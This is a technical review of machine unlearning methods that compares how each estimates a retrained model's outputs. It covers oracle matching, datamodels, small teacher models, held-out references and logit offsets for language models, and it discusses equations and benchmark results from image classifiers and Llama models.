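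The experiment fitted a model to 100 examples with 400 features each, then removed five examples at random. With λ = 4, matching the retrained model's predictions on all 100 examples was much faster than gradient descent on the remaining 95. Combining that gradient descent with gradient ascent on the five removed examples made quick progress at first and then diverged. Matching predictions on only the remaining examples made almost no progress.

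The forget examples matter in the last result because the 95 retain examples cover at most 95 of the 400 dimensions, and less than 0.01% of the required change in the weights lay in those dimensions. Errors on retain examples cannot move the weights in any other direction. Gradient descent still makes the required change because the penalty shrinks the weights in every direction, but this is slow when λ is small. Matching on the forget examples moves the weights directly in the directions that need to change.

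Let $X$ be the matrix with one row per training example, $X_R$ the same matrix without the forget examples, and η the learning rate. If $\theta_{\mathrm{full}}$ is the original model and $\theta_*$ the retrained one, the distance that remains after $t$ steps on the full data is

$$\theta_t-\theta_*=\big(I-2\eta(X_R^\top X_R+\lambda I)\big)^t(\theta_{\mathrm{full}}-\theta_*)\quad\text{for gradient descent}$$

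$$\theta_t-\theta_*=\big(I-2\eta X^\top X\big)^t(\theta_{\mathrm{full}}-\theta_*)\quad\text{for oracle matching}$$

For example, suppose only the forget examples cover a direction, and their squared components along it add up to 300. With η = 0.0005, each step of matching closes 30% of the gap in that direction, while each step of gradient descent closes 0.4% if λ is 4 and 40% if λ is 400. In the experiment, gradient descent was also slightly faster than matching when λ was 400.

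That exception disappears when each step uses only a few random examples, as in neural network training. Georgiev and colleagues proved that the expected squared distance to the retrained weights then shrinks exponentially for matching with a suitable fixed learning rate, while for gradient descent it cannot shrink faster than in proportion to $1/t^2$. At the retrained weights, the matching error is zero on every example, so a matching step doesn't move the weights, whichever examples it uses. For gradient descent, the errors and the penalty cancel out there only when summed over all the examples, so a step based on a few of them moves the weights off target. Lowering the learning rate reduces this noise but also slows progress.

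A computer can refit a ridge regression of this size exactly in moments, so unlearning is unnecessary there. The analysis also assumes access to the retrained model's real outputs, and its proofs do not extend to neural networks. But the analysis is consistent with one finding from the image classifiers, where a larger share of forget examples in the fine-tuning data improved the match on the forget set.

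### Predicting the outputs with datamodels

To do without the retrained model, Georgiev and colleagues use *datamodels*, which Andrew Ilyas and others introduced in 2022. A datamodel predicts a trained model's output on one picture from a list of the examples in its training set. The usual form is a simple sum:

$$\hat f_x(S')=\beta_0(x)+\sum_{i\in S'}\beta_i(x)$$

Here $S'$ is the training set and $\beta_i(x)$ is the influence of training example $i$ on the output for picture $x$. To find the influences, Georgiev and colleagues trained 20,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10. Each model gives one data point for a regression, consisting of the examples in its half and the logit it gave the picture. The regression favours solutions in which most influences are zero, since most training examples have little effect on the output for any particular picture. Each picture needs a separate regression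 for each of the ten classes.

The datamodel's prediction for the retain set is its prediction for all the data minus the influences of the forget examples. Since the original model's real output $f_x(\theta)$ is known, it can replace the prediction for all the data. This gives the simulated target, which Georgiev and colleagues call *DM-Direct*:

$$h(x)=f_x(\theta)-\sum_{i\in F}\beta_i(x)$$

The constant and the influences of the retain examples drop out. Suppose the original model has a margin of 4.0 on a picture of a dog in the forget set. The picture's influence on its own margin is 1.5, and two similar pictures in the forget set have influences of 0.7 and 0.3 on it. The target margin is 4.0 − 1.5 − 0.7 − 0.3 = 1.5. If the margin is the log-odds of the correct class, the model's confidence should fall from 98% to 82%. Subtracting only the picture's influence on itself would give a margin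 of 2.5 and a confidence of 92%, which is too high.

A picture's influence on itself is a version of the memorisation score from the first section. Georgiev and colleagues tested whether these scores alone were enough to predict the retrained model's outputs. They were enough for a random forget set, because two random pictures seldom have much effect on each other. The predictions were clearly worse for a forget set of related pictures, particularly for the pictures with the worst fit, and multiplying all the scores by a constant did not fix them. Real deletion requests are more likely to involve related pictures, since one person's photographs resemble each other.

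DM-Direct could be used for unlearning without fine-tuning if the developer corrected the original model's outputs before showing them to users. But every new input would need its own datamodel, and the developer would have to keep the original model, which may violate a privacy request. *Datamodel Matching* therefore puts the correction into the weights. The developer calculates $h(x)$ for the forget set and one fixed sample of the retain set, then runs oracle matching with these values in place of the retrained model's logits.

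On both image datasets, Datamodel Matching did nearly as well as matching the real outputs, and better than every earlier method in the comparison. Its test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was between 89.5% and 89.9%, compared with 88.3% to 88.5% for the retrained models. The extra point or so doesn't harm users, but it is another sign that the match is inexact. Gradient ascent reduced test accuracy to 11% for one of the nine forget sets.

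The CIFAR-10 results on related pictures also need some caution, because Georgiev and colleagues used the datamodels to find these groups, by looking for pictures with similar patterns of influence. The datamodels had therefore already detected the common influence of each group. This doesn't apply to Living-17, where the groups came from ImageNet's own categories.

### What the predictions cost

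The reported compute for Datamodel Matching covers only the fine-tuning. Georgiev and colleagues treat estimating the datamodels as a one-time computation that a developer can reuse for many deletion requests. They found that estimating the datamodels from 1,000 models was enough for effective unlearning. With more models, the datamodels predicted the effect of removing random subsets more accurately, but the KLoM scores levelled off.

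If training on half the data takes half the compute, training 1,000 such models takes as much compute as 500 full retrainings, and training 20,000 takes as much as 10,000. If each request then saves 95% of the compute for one retraining, the developer breaks even after about 530 requests with 1,000 models and about 10,500 with 20,000. Georgiev and colleagues tested only one request at a time. They expect that after many updates the model could drift so far that the datamodels need recalibrating, so it is unclear whether one set of datamodels would last long enough to save more compute than it took to produce.

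TRAK estimated the influences with about a thousandth of the compute that regression took. It approximates how an output would change if a training example counted slightly less, using compressed gradients from saved models, 300 in this case. The resulting unlearned models matched the retrained ones less closely than with regression, but still much more closely than those of SCRUB and the other earlier methods. Georgiev and colleagues acknowledge that even the most efficient attribution methods take at least about as much compute as training the original model, so a developer with a single request might as well retrain.

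### Attempts with language models

In a blog post about the method, Georgiev, Park and colleagues explain unlearning using the example of a language model that has to forget the Harry Potter books, but their experiments cover only image classifiers. A large part of the difficulty with language models is the number of outputs to predict. A forget set of 100 CIFAR-10 pictures has 1,000 logits, while one of 100 answers with 50 tokens each has 640 million if the model's vocabulary is 128,000 tokens.

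Work on language models in 2025 and 2026 has studied predicting the retrained model's outputs and matching them separately. Lee and colleagues matched the actual outputs of a model trained without the forget data. Other researchers improved the predictions but did not use them for unlearning.

*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) replaced the thousands of trained models with an exact calculation. It gives every training example a weight of 1 in the training loss, then works backwards through every step of the training run to find how the final loss on one test example would respond to a small change in each weight. Removing an example means reducing its weight from 1 to 0, so adding up the responses for a set of examples estimates the effect of removing the whole set. The estimate is additive, like a datamodel. It applies to one training run with a fixed random seed and order of examples, so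 it avoids the variation between retrainings.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested this on Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, which they fine-tuned on instruction data. When they removed a random 1% of that data, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses was 0.97. The earlier methods, including TRAK, did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate as they removed more data, because the method uses a linear approximation around the original training set and the true effect is nonlinear. They mention near-perfect unlearning as a possible application but did not try it.

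The method takes too much compute to suit a single unlearning request. Predicting the loss on one test example takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. Retraining once takes less and gives every output of the retrained model. The calculation is worthwhile only for someone who wants to know how each of many deletions would affect a few outputs, since one backward pass covers all possible forget sets.

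Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced the number of backward passes. One pass can handle a weighted combination of many predictions as easily as a single prediction, so they measured a few well-chosen combinations and estimated the individual influences from them. They tested this on a ResNet-9 and on a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short children's stories. For the language model, each prediction was the negative log-likelihood of a single token. The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes when they removed a random 1% of the training data. The two smaller budgets also need an extra forward calculation for each backward pass.

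| Backward passes for 500 predictions | ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 92-million-parameter language model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 (exact) | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

The exact method works very well on the language model, but it loses most of its accuracy with a tenth of the computation. Rank correlation is also a lenient test for this purpose. Predictions that were always double the true values would get a perfect score but be useless as training targets. In the language model with 100 passes, the error in the estimated influences was 73% as large as the influences themselves. Chen and colleagues did no unlearning, so their results don't show how much of this error a matching method would tolerate.

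*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses attribution for unlearning itself, without predicting the retrained model's outputs. Lu, Pan and colleagues consider influence functions to require too much computation for language models, and note that methods requiring retraining defeat the purpose of unlearning. They study a model fine-tuned on data from several owners, and train a classifier to identify whose data an answer most likely came from. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for answers that the classifier does not attribute to the owner who asked for deletion. The ideal attribution score is zero for every forget example, so the method doesn't need a separate target for each one.

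Lu and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B which book by an invented author showed the influence of his father's work as a radiologist. The original model's correct answer had an attribution score of 0.9998. The retrained model made up a title, "The X-Ray of Shadows", which scored 0.006, while the word "keen" repeated many times scored 0.28. Unlike gradient ascent, the score therefore favours a fluent invention over gibberish. Lu and colleagues report a better balance between forgetting and general usefulness than earlier methods achieved. But any answer that the classifier links to another owner can score close to zero, even if the retrained model would be unlikely to give it.

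## Can a smaller model, a partly trained one or unseen data stand in for the retrained model?

Predicting the retrained model's outputs from the influence of individual examples takes hundreds of training runs, too many for a developer with a single deletion request. References that need less compute include a small model trained on part of the retain set, a full-sized model trained for only a few epochs, and the original model's predictions on images it never trained on. All three have worked to some degree in tests on image classifiers.

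A model that has trained on too little data recognises fewer of the forget examples than the retrained model would, so imitating it removes knowledge that retraining would have kept. Imitating the original model's behaviour on unseen pictures can keep knowledge that retraining would have removed, because some of its skill on those pictures may come from the forget set.

### A small teacher trained on neighbours

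Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, introduced Local Teacher Distillation. In their main experiment, the original model is a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100, and the forget set is half of the "couch" class, about 250 pictures. A retrained model can still learn from the other 250 couches, and it recognises 47.4% of the deleted ones. Neither the true label nor a random label is therefore a good target. The method has five steps:

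1. Run every training picture through the original model and record the activations of the layer just before the output. These numbers are the picture's representation.
2. Average the representations of the forget pictures, and rank the retained pictures by their cosine similarity to this average.
3. Take the 1,000 most similar retained pictures and train a ResNet-8, a much smaller network, on them with their ordinary labels until it gets 99% of them right.
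4. Run the forget pictures through the small network. For each picture, keep the three most probable classes and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1.
5. Fine-tune the original model for 20 epochs on the retain set's labels and the small network's probabilities.

With $g_k(x)$ for the rescaled probability of class $k$, the loss in the last step is

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in R}-\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)\;+\;\beta\sum_{x\in F}\Big(-\sum_k g_k(x)\ln p_\theta(k\mid x)\Big)$$

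where β is 2 in the experiment. The second sum differs from the total of $\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,p_\theta)$ over the forget set only by a constant, so this is the general matching objective with a cheap reference.

If there are too few neighbours, they may all be couches, and the small network would learn to call everything a couch, while too many would include pictures that have little to do with couches. Dolgova and Stich choose the number without a retrained model. They apply one step of gradient ascent on the forget set to a copy of the original model, then find the retained pictures that lose the most accuracy and look at how similar they are to the forget set.

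### Why a wrong target damages similar examples

The choice of neighbours is based on an analysis of linear models. In linear regression, the prediction for an example $x$ is $x^\top\theta$. A step of gradient ascent on a forgotten example $x_f$ adds a multiple of $x_f$ to the weights, so the prediction for another example $x_q$ changes by the same multiple of $x_q^\top x_f$. Dolgova and Stich show that on a large dataset the extra squared error, compared with retraining, is roughly proportional to $(x_q^\top x_f)^2$. For vectors of length 1, this error is about sixteen times as large for an example with a similarity of 0.8 to the forgotten one as for an example with a similarity of 0.2. They found the same pattern when they used gradient ascent or random labels to make a network forget the digit 9. The digits with representations closest to those of 9 lost the most accuracy.

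Fine-tuning on the retain set repairs only part of the damage. Dolgova and Stich studied logistic regression with at least as many features as examples, trained on random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the whole retain set. With almost no weight decay, the resulting model agrees with the retrained model on every example in the retain set, but not necessarily on new examples.

Suppose the representation of a new picture is the average of those of a retained picture and a forgotten one. The retrained model gives the retained picture a logit of 4 and the forgotten one a logit of 2, so it gives the new picture a logit of 3, or 95% confidence. Random labels average out to a logit of 0 on the forgotten picture, which lowers the new picture's logit to 2, or 88% confidence. The retained picture keeps its correct logit of 4, so a check on the retain set would not detect the error.

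The same arithmetic applies to any wrong target. If a poorly trained reference gave the forgotten picture a logit of −2, the new picture would end up with a logit of 1 and a confidence of 73%, which is worse than with random labels. The proofs assume fixed features, but fine-tuning a deep network changes them, so the proofs explain the pattern without predicting its size.

### How close the small teacher comes

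The table gives accuracies after deleting half of the couches. The average gap is the difference from the retrained model, averaged over accuracy on the forget, retain and test sets and a membership inference score. Influence unlearning estimates the change in the weights directly, without repeated training.

| Model | Deleted couches | Retained couches | Unseen couches | All test pictures | Average gap (points) |
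|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 47.4% | 99.7% | 49.6% | 72.1% | 0 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 53.4% | 97.4% | 43.0% | 70.8% | 2.4 |
| Influence unlearning | 70.6% | 74.6% | 32.0% | 71.5% | 6.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6% | 66.6% | 31.0% | 69.6% | 7.7 |
| Random labels | 73.2% | 88.2% | 50.2% | 67.9% | 12.2 |

Local Teacher Distillation took about 15% as long as retraining. Its accuracy on the deleted couches had a standard deviation of 8.4 points over five runs, so the six-point difference from retraining is within the noise. Influence unlearning made the model misclassify a quarter of the couches it was supposed to keep, yet it had the second-smallest average gap, because damage to one class has little effect on an average over 100.

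Dolgova and Stich then varied only the pictures used to train the small network, which isolates the effect of the reference.

| The teacher's 1,000 training pictures | Teacher on deleted couches | Unlearned model on deleted couches | Unlearned model on unseen couches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest to the forget set | 47.9% | 53.4% | 43.0% |
| Random | 0.3% | 20.0% | 37.6% |
| Farthest from the forget set | 0.0% | 15.9% | 37.8% |

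None of the three teachers trained on the forget set, so all meet the definition of a reference model. But a random sample of 1,000 retained pictures contains only about five couches, and a network can't learn to recognise couches from so few. The unlearned model that imitated the teacher trained on such a sample got 80% of the deleted couches wrong, compared with 53% for the retrained model. A developer who looked only at the forget accuracy might mistake this for more thorough forgetting. Overall test accuracy would not reveal the problem either, since it was between 70.5% and 70.8% with all three teachers.

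Even the best of these teachers appears somewhat too weak. Dolgova and Stich repeated the experiment with five other classes. In all six, the unlearned model was 4.6 to 12.9 points less accurate than the retrained one on unseen pictures of the affected class. The problem was worse when they deleted 90% of the couches, which left about 50 to learn from. The retrained model recognised 98.8% of those 50, and the unlearned model 75.6%. The other methods in the comparison still did worse on average within the class.

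A teacher can also be too accurate on the deleted data. In one variant, the teacher was a small network on top of the original model's frozen features. It trained only on retained neighbours, yet it recognised 98.5% of the deleted couches, because the features came from a model that had trained on them. The unlearned model then recognised 99.4%, so it had forgotten almost nothing. When Dolgova and Stich instead trained a full ResNet-56 from scratch on the neighbours, the result was 53.3%, almost the same as with the ResNet-8. The teacher's size therefore mattered much less than the data used to train it and its underlying features.

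The method assumes that the retain set contains enough pictures similar to the ones being forgotten. The version in these experiments also assumes that the forget pictures resemble each other, because it looks for neighbours of their average. For a mixed forget set, Dolgova and Stich suggest grouping the pictures and finding neighbours for each group, but did not test this.

### A reference trained for a few epochs

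Another way to save computation is to start retraining and stop early. *Breaking the Trilemma of Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency via Controllable Machine Unlearning* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called ConMU. It trains a new network, with the same architecture as the original model, on the retain set for a few epochs. It then fine-tunes the original model with the ordinary training loss plus the KL divergence from the new network's outputs. ConMU also leaves out very easy and very hard training pictures. It adds random noise to the forget pictures, so the original model learns to match the new network on noisy versions of them.

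Liu and colleagues measured the effect of longer training on a ResNet-18 that had to forget a random 20% of CIFAR-10. Their score combines three measures $m$, which are accuracy on the forget set, accuracy on the retain set and a membership inference result:

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_{m}\frac{|m_{\mathrm{unl}}-m_{\mathrm{ret}}|}{m_{\mathrm{ret}}}\Big)$$

A score of 1 means the unlearned and retrained models agree on all three. Training the reference for three epochs instead of two increased the total runtime from 68 to 83 seconds and the score by 26%. The gains then became smaller, and increasing the runtime from 100 to 167 seconds raised the score only from 0.776 to 0.812. Full retraining took 934 seconds.

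The method assumes that a few epochs are enough to learn what the retain set implies about the forget examples. This is more likely to hold for typical pictures than for unusual ones, which networks tend to learn later. The main results also suggest that the student ends up somewhat undertrained, like the reference. ConMU's accuracy was 81.2% on the forget set, close to the retrained model's 80.5%, but 81.8% on the retain set, compared with 91.5% for the retrained model. A network that stops training early has not fitted its training pictures closely, and a student that imitates it loses some of its own fit to them. ConMU's filtering of the training pictures may also have contributed to the loss.

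### Unseen examples as the reference

A developer can also avoid training a second model by using the original model's behaviour on unseen pictures as the target. This assumes that the retrained model would treat a forgotten picture like any other picture it had never seen. SCRUB's rewinding step uses similar unseen pictures to choose a checkpoint. *Reference-Guided Machine Unlearning* (Mirlach, Laguna and Vogt, 2026) introduces Reference-Guided Unlearning, which uses them to produce the training target.

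The method needs a labelled held-out set from the same source as the training data. For each batch $B$ of forget pictures, it draws a batch $H$ of held-out pictures with the same number from each class. A frozen copy of the original model classifies them, and the average of its outputs becomes the target for every picture in $B$:

$$q(B)=\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{x\in H}p_{\mathrm{orig}}(\cdot\mid x)$$

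The loss is the average of $\mathrm{KL}(q(B)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x))$ over the forget batch, plus the ordinary training loss on retained pictures. The extra computation is small because the original model only has to classify the held-out pictures.

The approach assumes that the original and retrained models treat unseen pictures alike. That is reasonable when the forget set is a small random sample, and Mirlach and colleagues found support for it in that setting by comparing targets from the original model with targets from a retrained one. It would be a poor assumption for the couches. A model trained on 500 couches should recognise unseen ones better than a model trained on 250, so its predictions would retain some of what it learned from the deleted pictures. If the forget set were the entire class, the original model would still recognise held-out couches, and its predictions would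 train the student to keep recognising them.

The averaging also makes the target nearly uniform when a batch is drawn evenly from all the classes, although Mirlach and colleagues distinguish their target from a uniform one. Suppose a batch has one picture from each of ten classes, and the original model gives each held-out picture's correct class a probability of 95% and divides the other 5% equally. The average over the batch is exactly 10% for every class, so the target for a picture of a cat is 10% "cat", although a retrained model might give that class 95%. A separate average for each class would avoid this.

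The results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 that had to forget a random 10% of its training data. The attack score is the probability that a membership attack ranks a forget example above an unseen one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Model | Forget accuracy | Test accuracy | Attack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100.0% | 94.3% | 59.5% |
| Retrained | 94.3% | 93.8% | 50.2% |
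| Reference-Guided Unlearning | 96.7% | 90.6% | 51.0% |
| Random teacher | 98.6% | 90.9% | 51.8% |

Reference-Guided Unlearning nearly defeated the attack, but so did the random teacher, whose targets are also close to uniform, and both lowered test accuracy by about three points. Forget accuracy can remain high because training on the retain set counteracts these targets, and because a picture counts as correct as long as its true class is the most probable. Averaged over these measures and retain accuracy, Reference-Guided Unlearning differed from the retrained model by 2.0 points and the random teacher by 2.4. Of the ten unlearning methods, Reference-Guided Unlearning came closest to the retrained model when the forget set was 1% or 50% of the data, and also on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, with a vision transformer and a forget set of 10% or 50%.

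For a language model, new question-and-answer pairs could replace held-out pictures. A developer could write questions like those in the forget set, but about facts the model has never encountered, and stop unlearning when the average loss on the forgotten answers matches the average loss on the new ones. The comparison would be fair only if the new answers were as hard to guess as the forgotten ones would be after retraining. Matching the loss also controls only how improbable the old answer becomes, not what the model answers instead.

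### Using the difference between two weak models

The references so far supply a complete target, so the student copies their weaknesses along with the effect of removing the data. Dine and Furon (2026), in *Behavioral Guarantees for Proxy Based Unlearning*, use two weak models, or proxies, and transfer only the difference between them. One proxy, $\hat p$, represents all the data, and the other, $\hat p_R$, represents the retain set. With $z_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)$ for the original model's logits, the corrected output is

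$$q_\eta(\cdot\mid x)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(z_{\mathrm{orig}}(x)+\eta\,[\ln\hat p_R(\cdot\mid x)-\ln\hat p(\cdot\mid x)]\big)$$

where η sets the size of the correction. A developer can apply it to the outputs directly or use it as a target for fine-tuning. Datamodel Matching has this form with η = 1, and so do methods that shift a large language model's logits with small auxiliary models.

Suppose the original model is 98% confident that a picture shows a vehicle, while the proxy trained on all the data is 90% confident and the proxy trained on the retain set is 60% confident. With η = 1, the corrected confidence is about 89%. A student that imitated the retain proxy alone would drop to 60%, even though part of that proxy's doubt has nothing to do with the deleted data. The proxy trained on all the data shares this unrelated doubt, so subtracting its output removes much of it.

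The guarantees concern the average distance between the corrected model and an ideal distribution $p_R(\cdot\mid x)$, which gives the true probability of each label in the population that the retain set came from:

$$D(\eta)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_R(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q_\eta(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The average is over inputs from the original data distribution, and $D(0)$ is the distance before unlearning. Dine and Furon show that

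$$D(\eta)=D(0)+Z(\eta)+\eta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p_R\,\|\,\hat p_R)-\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p_R\,\|\,\hat p)\Big)$$

$$Z(\eta)=\mathbb{E}_x\ln\sum_y p_{\mathrm{orig}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\hat p_R(y\mid x)}{\hat p(y\mid x)}\right)^{\eta}$$

The term $Z(\eta)$ comes from rescaling the corrected probabilities so that they add up to 1. It is zero at η = 0 and convex, so if it decreases at first, it stays below zero until it returns to zero at a single later point, $\eta_{\max}$. A developer can find that point numerically without a retrained model. The last term is also zero or negative if the retain proxy is at least as close to the ideal distribution, on average, as the proxy for all the data. If that holds and η is at most $\eta_{\max}$, then $D(\eta)\le D(0)$, so the theorem guarantees that the correction does not make the average match worse, but it doesn't guarantee any particular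 improvement.

A second result drops the condition on the proxies. For any η up to $\eta_{\max}$,

$$D(\eta)\le(1-\eta)\,D(0)+\eta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p_R\,\|\,\hat p_R)-\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)\Big)+\eta\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{orig}})+r\Big)$$

where $p$ is the true label distribution for all the data and $r$ is a remainder that scales with the forget set's share of the data. The middle term contains the difference between the two proxies' errors, so it can be small even if both proxies are poor. The remaining terms are the original model's own error, which unlearning cannot change, and the remainder, which Dine and Furon call not really tractable.

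Neither result bounds the distance from the retrained model, which is only an imperfect estimate of the ideal distribution. The results also don't cover individual examples. If the forget set makes up 1% of the inputs and its divergence rises from 1 to 3 nats, the overall average rises by only 0.02 nats. If divergence on the other 99% fell by 0.03 nats, the overall average would still fall, and the theorem would hold even if every forget example had become worse.

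The condition on the proxies is also only partly testable. On held-out retain data, a developer can check which proxy gives the true labels more probability. There is no such check for the forget set, because nobody knows the ideal distribution there. The forget set is where the developer most needs the correction to be right, though Dine and Furon argue that this part of the condition carries little weight because the set is usually small. In their experiments, the condition failed in a substantial number of runs with a ResNet-18 or with deliberately weakened proxies. The partial test caught nearly all of these failures. When it detects one, the method leaves the model unchanged.

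### How well the difference works

In the main experiments, classifiers trained to separate vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10 had to forget one kind of vehicle or animal, such as aeroplanes. Most of the classifiers were a small trainable head on DINOv2, a pretrained vision model with fixed weights. For the best proxies, Dine and Furon fitted Gaussians to the DINOv2 features, with a separate mean for each combination of class and forget or retain status. The table shows the results for aeroplanes when every method had at most 10% of the retraining time. The last row gives the divergence between independently retrained models.

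| Model | Aeroplanes classified as vehicles | KL from retrained, forget set (nats) | KL from retrained, test set (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100% | 5.0 | 0.49 |
| Gaussian proxies | 61.9% | 0.48 | 0.062 |
| Random labels and fine-tuning | 1.2% | 9.5 | 0.81 |
| SCRUB | 4.1% | 29 | 2.6 |
| Retrained | 59.1% | 0.010 | 0.0011 |

The proxies removed about nine tenths of the divergence on the forget set, while SCRUB and random labels increased it. But the corrected model was still about fifty times further from a retrained model than two retrained models are from each other. Retraining covered only the head, so the comparison does not show whether the DINOv2 features still contain knowledge of aeroplanes. The improvement was smaller with a ResNet-18, whose features fitted the Gaussian proxies less well.

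Dine and Furon also tested partly trained models as proxies, using datamodels. The standard datamodels barely worked, because each model trained on a random half of the data, which almost always includes many aeroplanes. With 1,000 models and a linear head, the unlearned classifier still classified 98.8% of the aeroplanes as vehicles, compared with 51.6% after retraining. When Dine and Furon instead included or left out each kind of vehicle or animal as a whole, 200 models were enough to lower the figure to 48.6%.

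They then stopped training those 200 models at 80% training accuracy. The predicted correction became much too small, and the classifier again called 94.3% of the aeroplanes vehicles. Setting η to $\eta_{\max}$ (2.38) lowered this to 54.7% and reduced the divergence on the forget set from 2.69 to 0.33 nats. The partly trained models had therefore predicted roughly the right direction of change but less than half the size. The rescaling was less accurate for a head with a hidden layer. It reduced the divergence from 0.84 to 0.35 nats, but the classifier then called only 41.6% of the aeroplanes vehicles, compared with 59.1% for the retrained model.

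## How is a reference made for a language model too large to retrain?

Meta used more than 184,000 GPU-hours to pretrain Llama 2 7B, which was small for a language model even in 2023. Few developers can repeat such a run, and many don't have the retain data needed to train even a small substitute. Most references for language models therefore come from models that saw the forget data. The developer edits the outputs of such a model to estimate what a model that never saw that data would have predicted.

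### Subtracting what further training adds

Eldan and Russinovich (2023), in *Who's Harry Potter?*, tried to make the chat version of Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books. For each token in the books they wanted the *generic prediction*, meaning the token that a model without the books would have predicted. Nobody can train a finished model less, but it is easy to train it more. They fine-tuned a copy of the original model on the books and assumed that the tokens whose logits rose were the ones specific to the books. With $v_{\mathrm{baseline}}$ for the original model's logits and $v_{\mathrm{reinforced}}$ for the copy's, the estimate is

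$$v_{\mathrm{generic}}=v_{\mathrm{baseline}}-\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\mathrm{reinforced}}-v_{\mathrm{baseline}}\big)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the formula lowers the logits that rose and leaves the others unchanged. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. The table below shows an example with invented logits and only three possible next tokens after "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw".

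| | Ron | Hermione | his |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logits | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Original probabilities | 70.5% | 25.9% | 3.5% |
| Reinforced logits, case A | 7 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Generic logits, case A | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Generic probabilities, case A | 11.4% | 4.2% | 84.4% |
| Reinforced logits, case B | 5.8 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Generic logits, case B | 6 | −5 | 3 |
| Generic probabilities, case B | 95.3% | 0.0% | 4.7% |

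In case A, further training raises the logits of both names, and the subtraction leaves "his" as the most likely token. In case B, the copy has learned the books well enough to predict Hermione at this point in the story. Ron's logit falls slightly, so the formula leaves it unchanged, and Hermione's probability shifts to Ron. The prediction that was supposed to be generic now gives a character from the books a 95% probability.

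Eldan and Russinovich describe this failure themselves, along with a second one that occurs when the prompt already contains names from the books. The original model then gives the continuation such a high probability that further training hardly changes it, which leaves little to subtract. Subtraction alone had no effect on how the model completed basic prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are".

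Eldan and Russinovich therefore added a second step. GPT-4 listed about 1,500 expressions peculiar to the books and suggested a replacement for each, such as "Jon" for Harry, "Skyball" for Quidditch and "Mystic Academy" for Hogwarts. After making these replacements in a passage, they ran the original model on it and used its predictions as the starting point for the generic predictions. They then subtracted the rise in logits as before, kept the most likely token at each position, and fine-tuned the original model to predict it after the text without the replacements. The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour.

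The score for familiarity with the books, based on 300 prompts, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 44.0% to 41.4%. Training on the translated text without the subtraction could reach the same familiarity score, but it lowered scores on general benchmarks more.

Nobody had trained Llama 2 without Harry Potter, so Eldan and Russinovich could not measure the distance to a retrained model, but their way of constructing the reference does cause some errors. After "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is", any competent model would predict "Harry", but the translated text leads to a prediction of "Jon". They had to leave such repeated names out of the loss. Keeping only the most likely token also discards the rest of the distribution, so training pushes the model to be more certain than a retrained model would be. After "Harry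 Potter studies", the probability of "the" rose from 9% to 57%.

The unlearned model also kept some traces of the books. It still supplied the books' insult for people with non-magical parents, and when asked for fictional schools it listed Hogwarts, now as part of a "Harry Hex" series. Eldan and Russinovich suspect that these traces came from text about the books that was not in their forget set.

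### Offsets from small models

Another group of methods leaves the large model alone and computes the correction with smaller ones. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*, start with two copies of one small model. They freeze one copy, train the other, and add the difference to the large model's logits:

$$z=z_{\mathrm{large}}+\alpha\,(z_{\mathrm{tuned}}-z_{\mathrm{frozen}})$$

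The difference is zero at first. The tuned copy then trains on the forget set, but the loss applies to the combined output $z$, so the copy learns an offset that makes the large model's answers on the forget set unlikely. Huang and colleagues call this δ-unlearning. It needs the large model's logits but not its weights, so a developer could use it on a model available only through another company's service.

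The offset doesn't estimate a retrained model. It can be trained with gradient ascent or any other existing objective, and gradient ascent still provides no target outputs to match. To decide how far to unlearn, Huang and colleagues adjusted the learning rate until the model's answers on TOFU's forget set overlapped with the correct answers about as much as a retrained model's did. They used Llama 2 13B as the large model and Llama 2 7B as the small one.

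| Model | Overlap with correct forget answers | Probability of forget answers | Probability of retain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.6 | 98.3 | 97.9 |
| Retrained | 38.9 | 15.2 | 97.7 |
| Gradient ascent on the large model | 38.8 | 3.4 | 8.0 |
| Gradient ascent through the offset | 38.6 | 15.2 | 26.1 |

The offset exactly reproduced the retrained model's probability for the forget answers without being tuned to do so. But it also removed most of the model's confidence in its answers about the authors it was supposed to remember. The result also depends on α. For an invented author in the forget set who wrote about geology, the model's answer was still geology with α at 0.5, mythology at 1, and gibberish at 5.

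Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, train a single small assistant to do the opposite of unlearning. It learns to predict the forget documents and to give every token equal probability on the retain documents. Their method, ULD, then subtracts its logits:

$$z=z_{\mathrm{orig}}-\alpha\,z_{\mathrm{assistant}}$$

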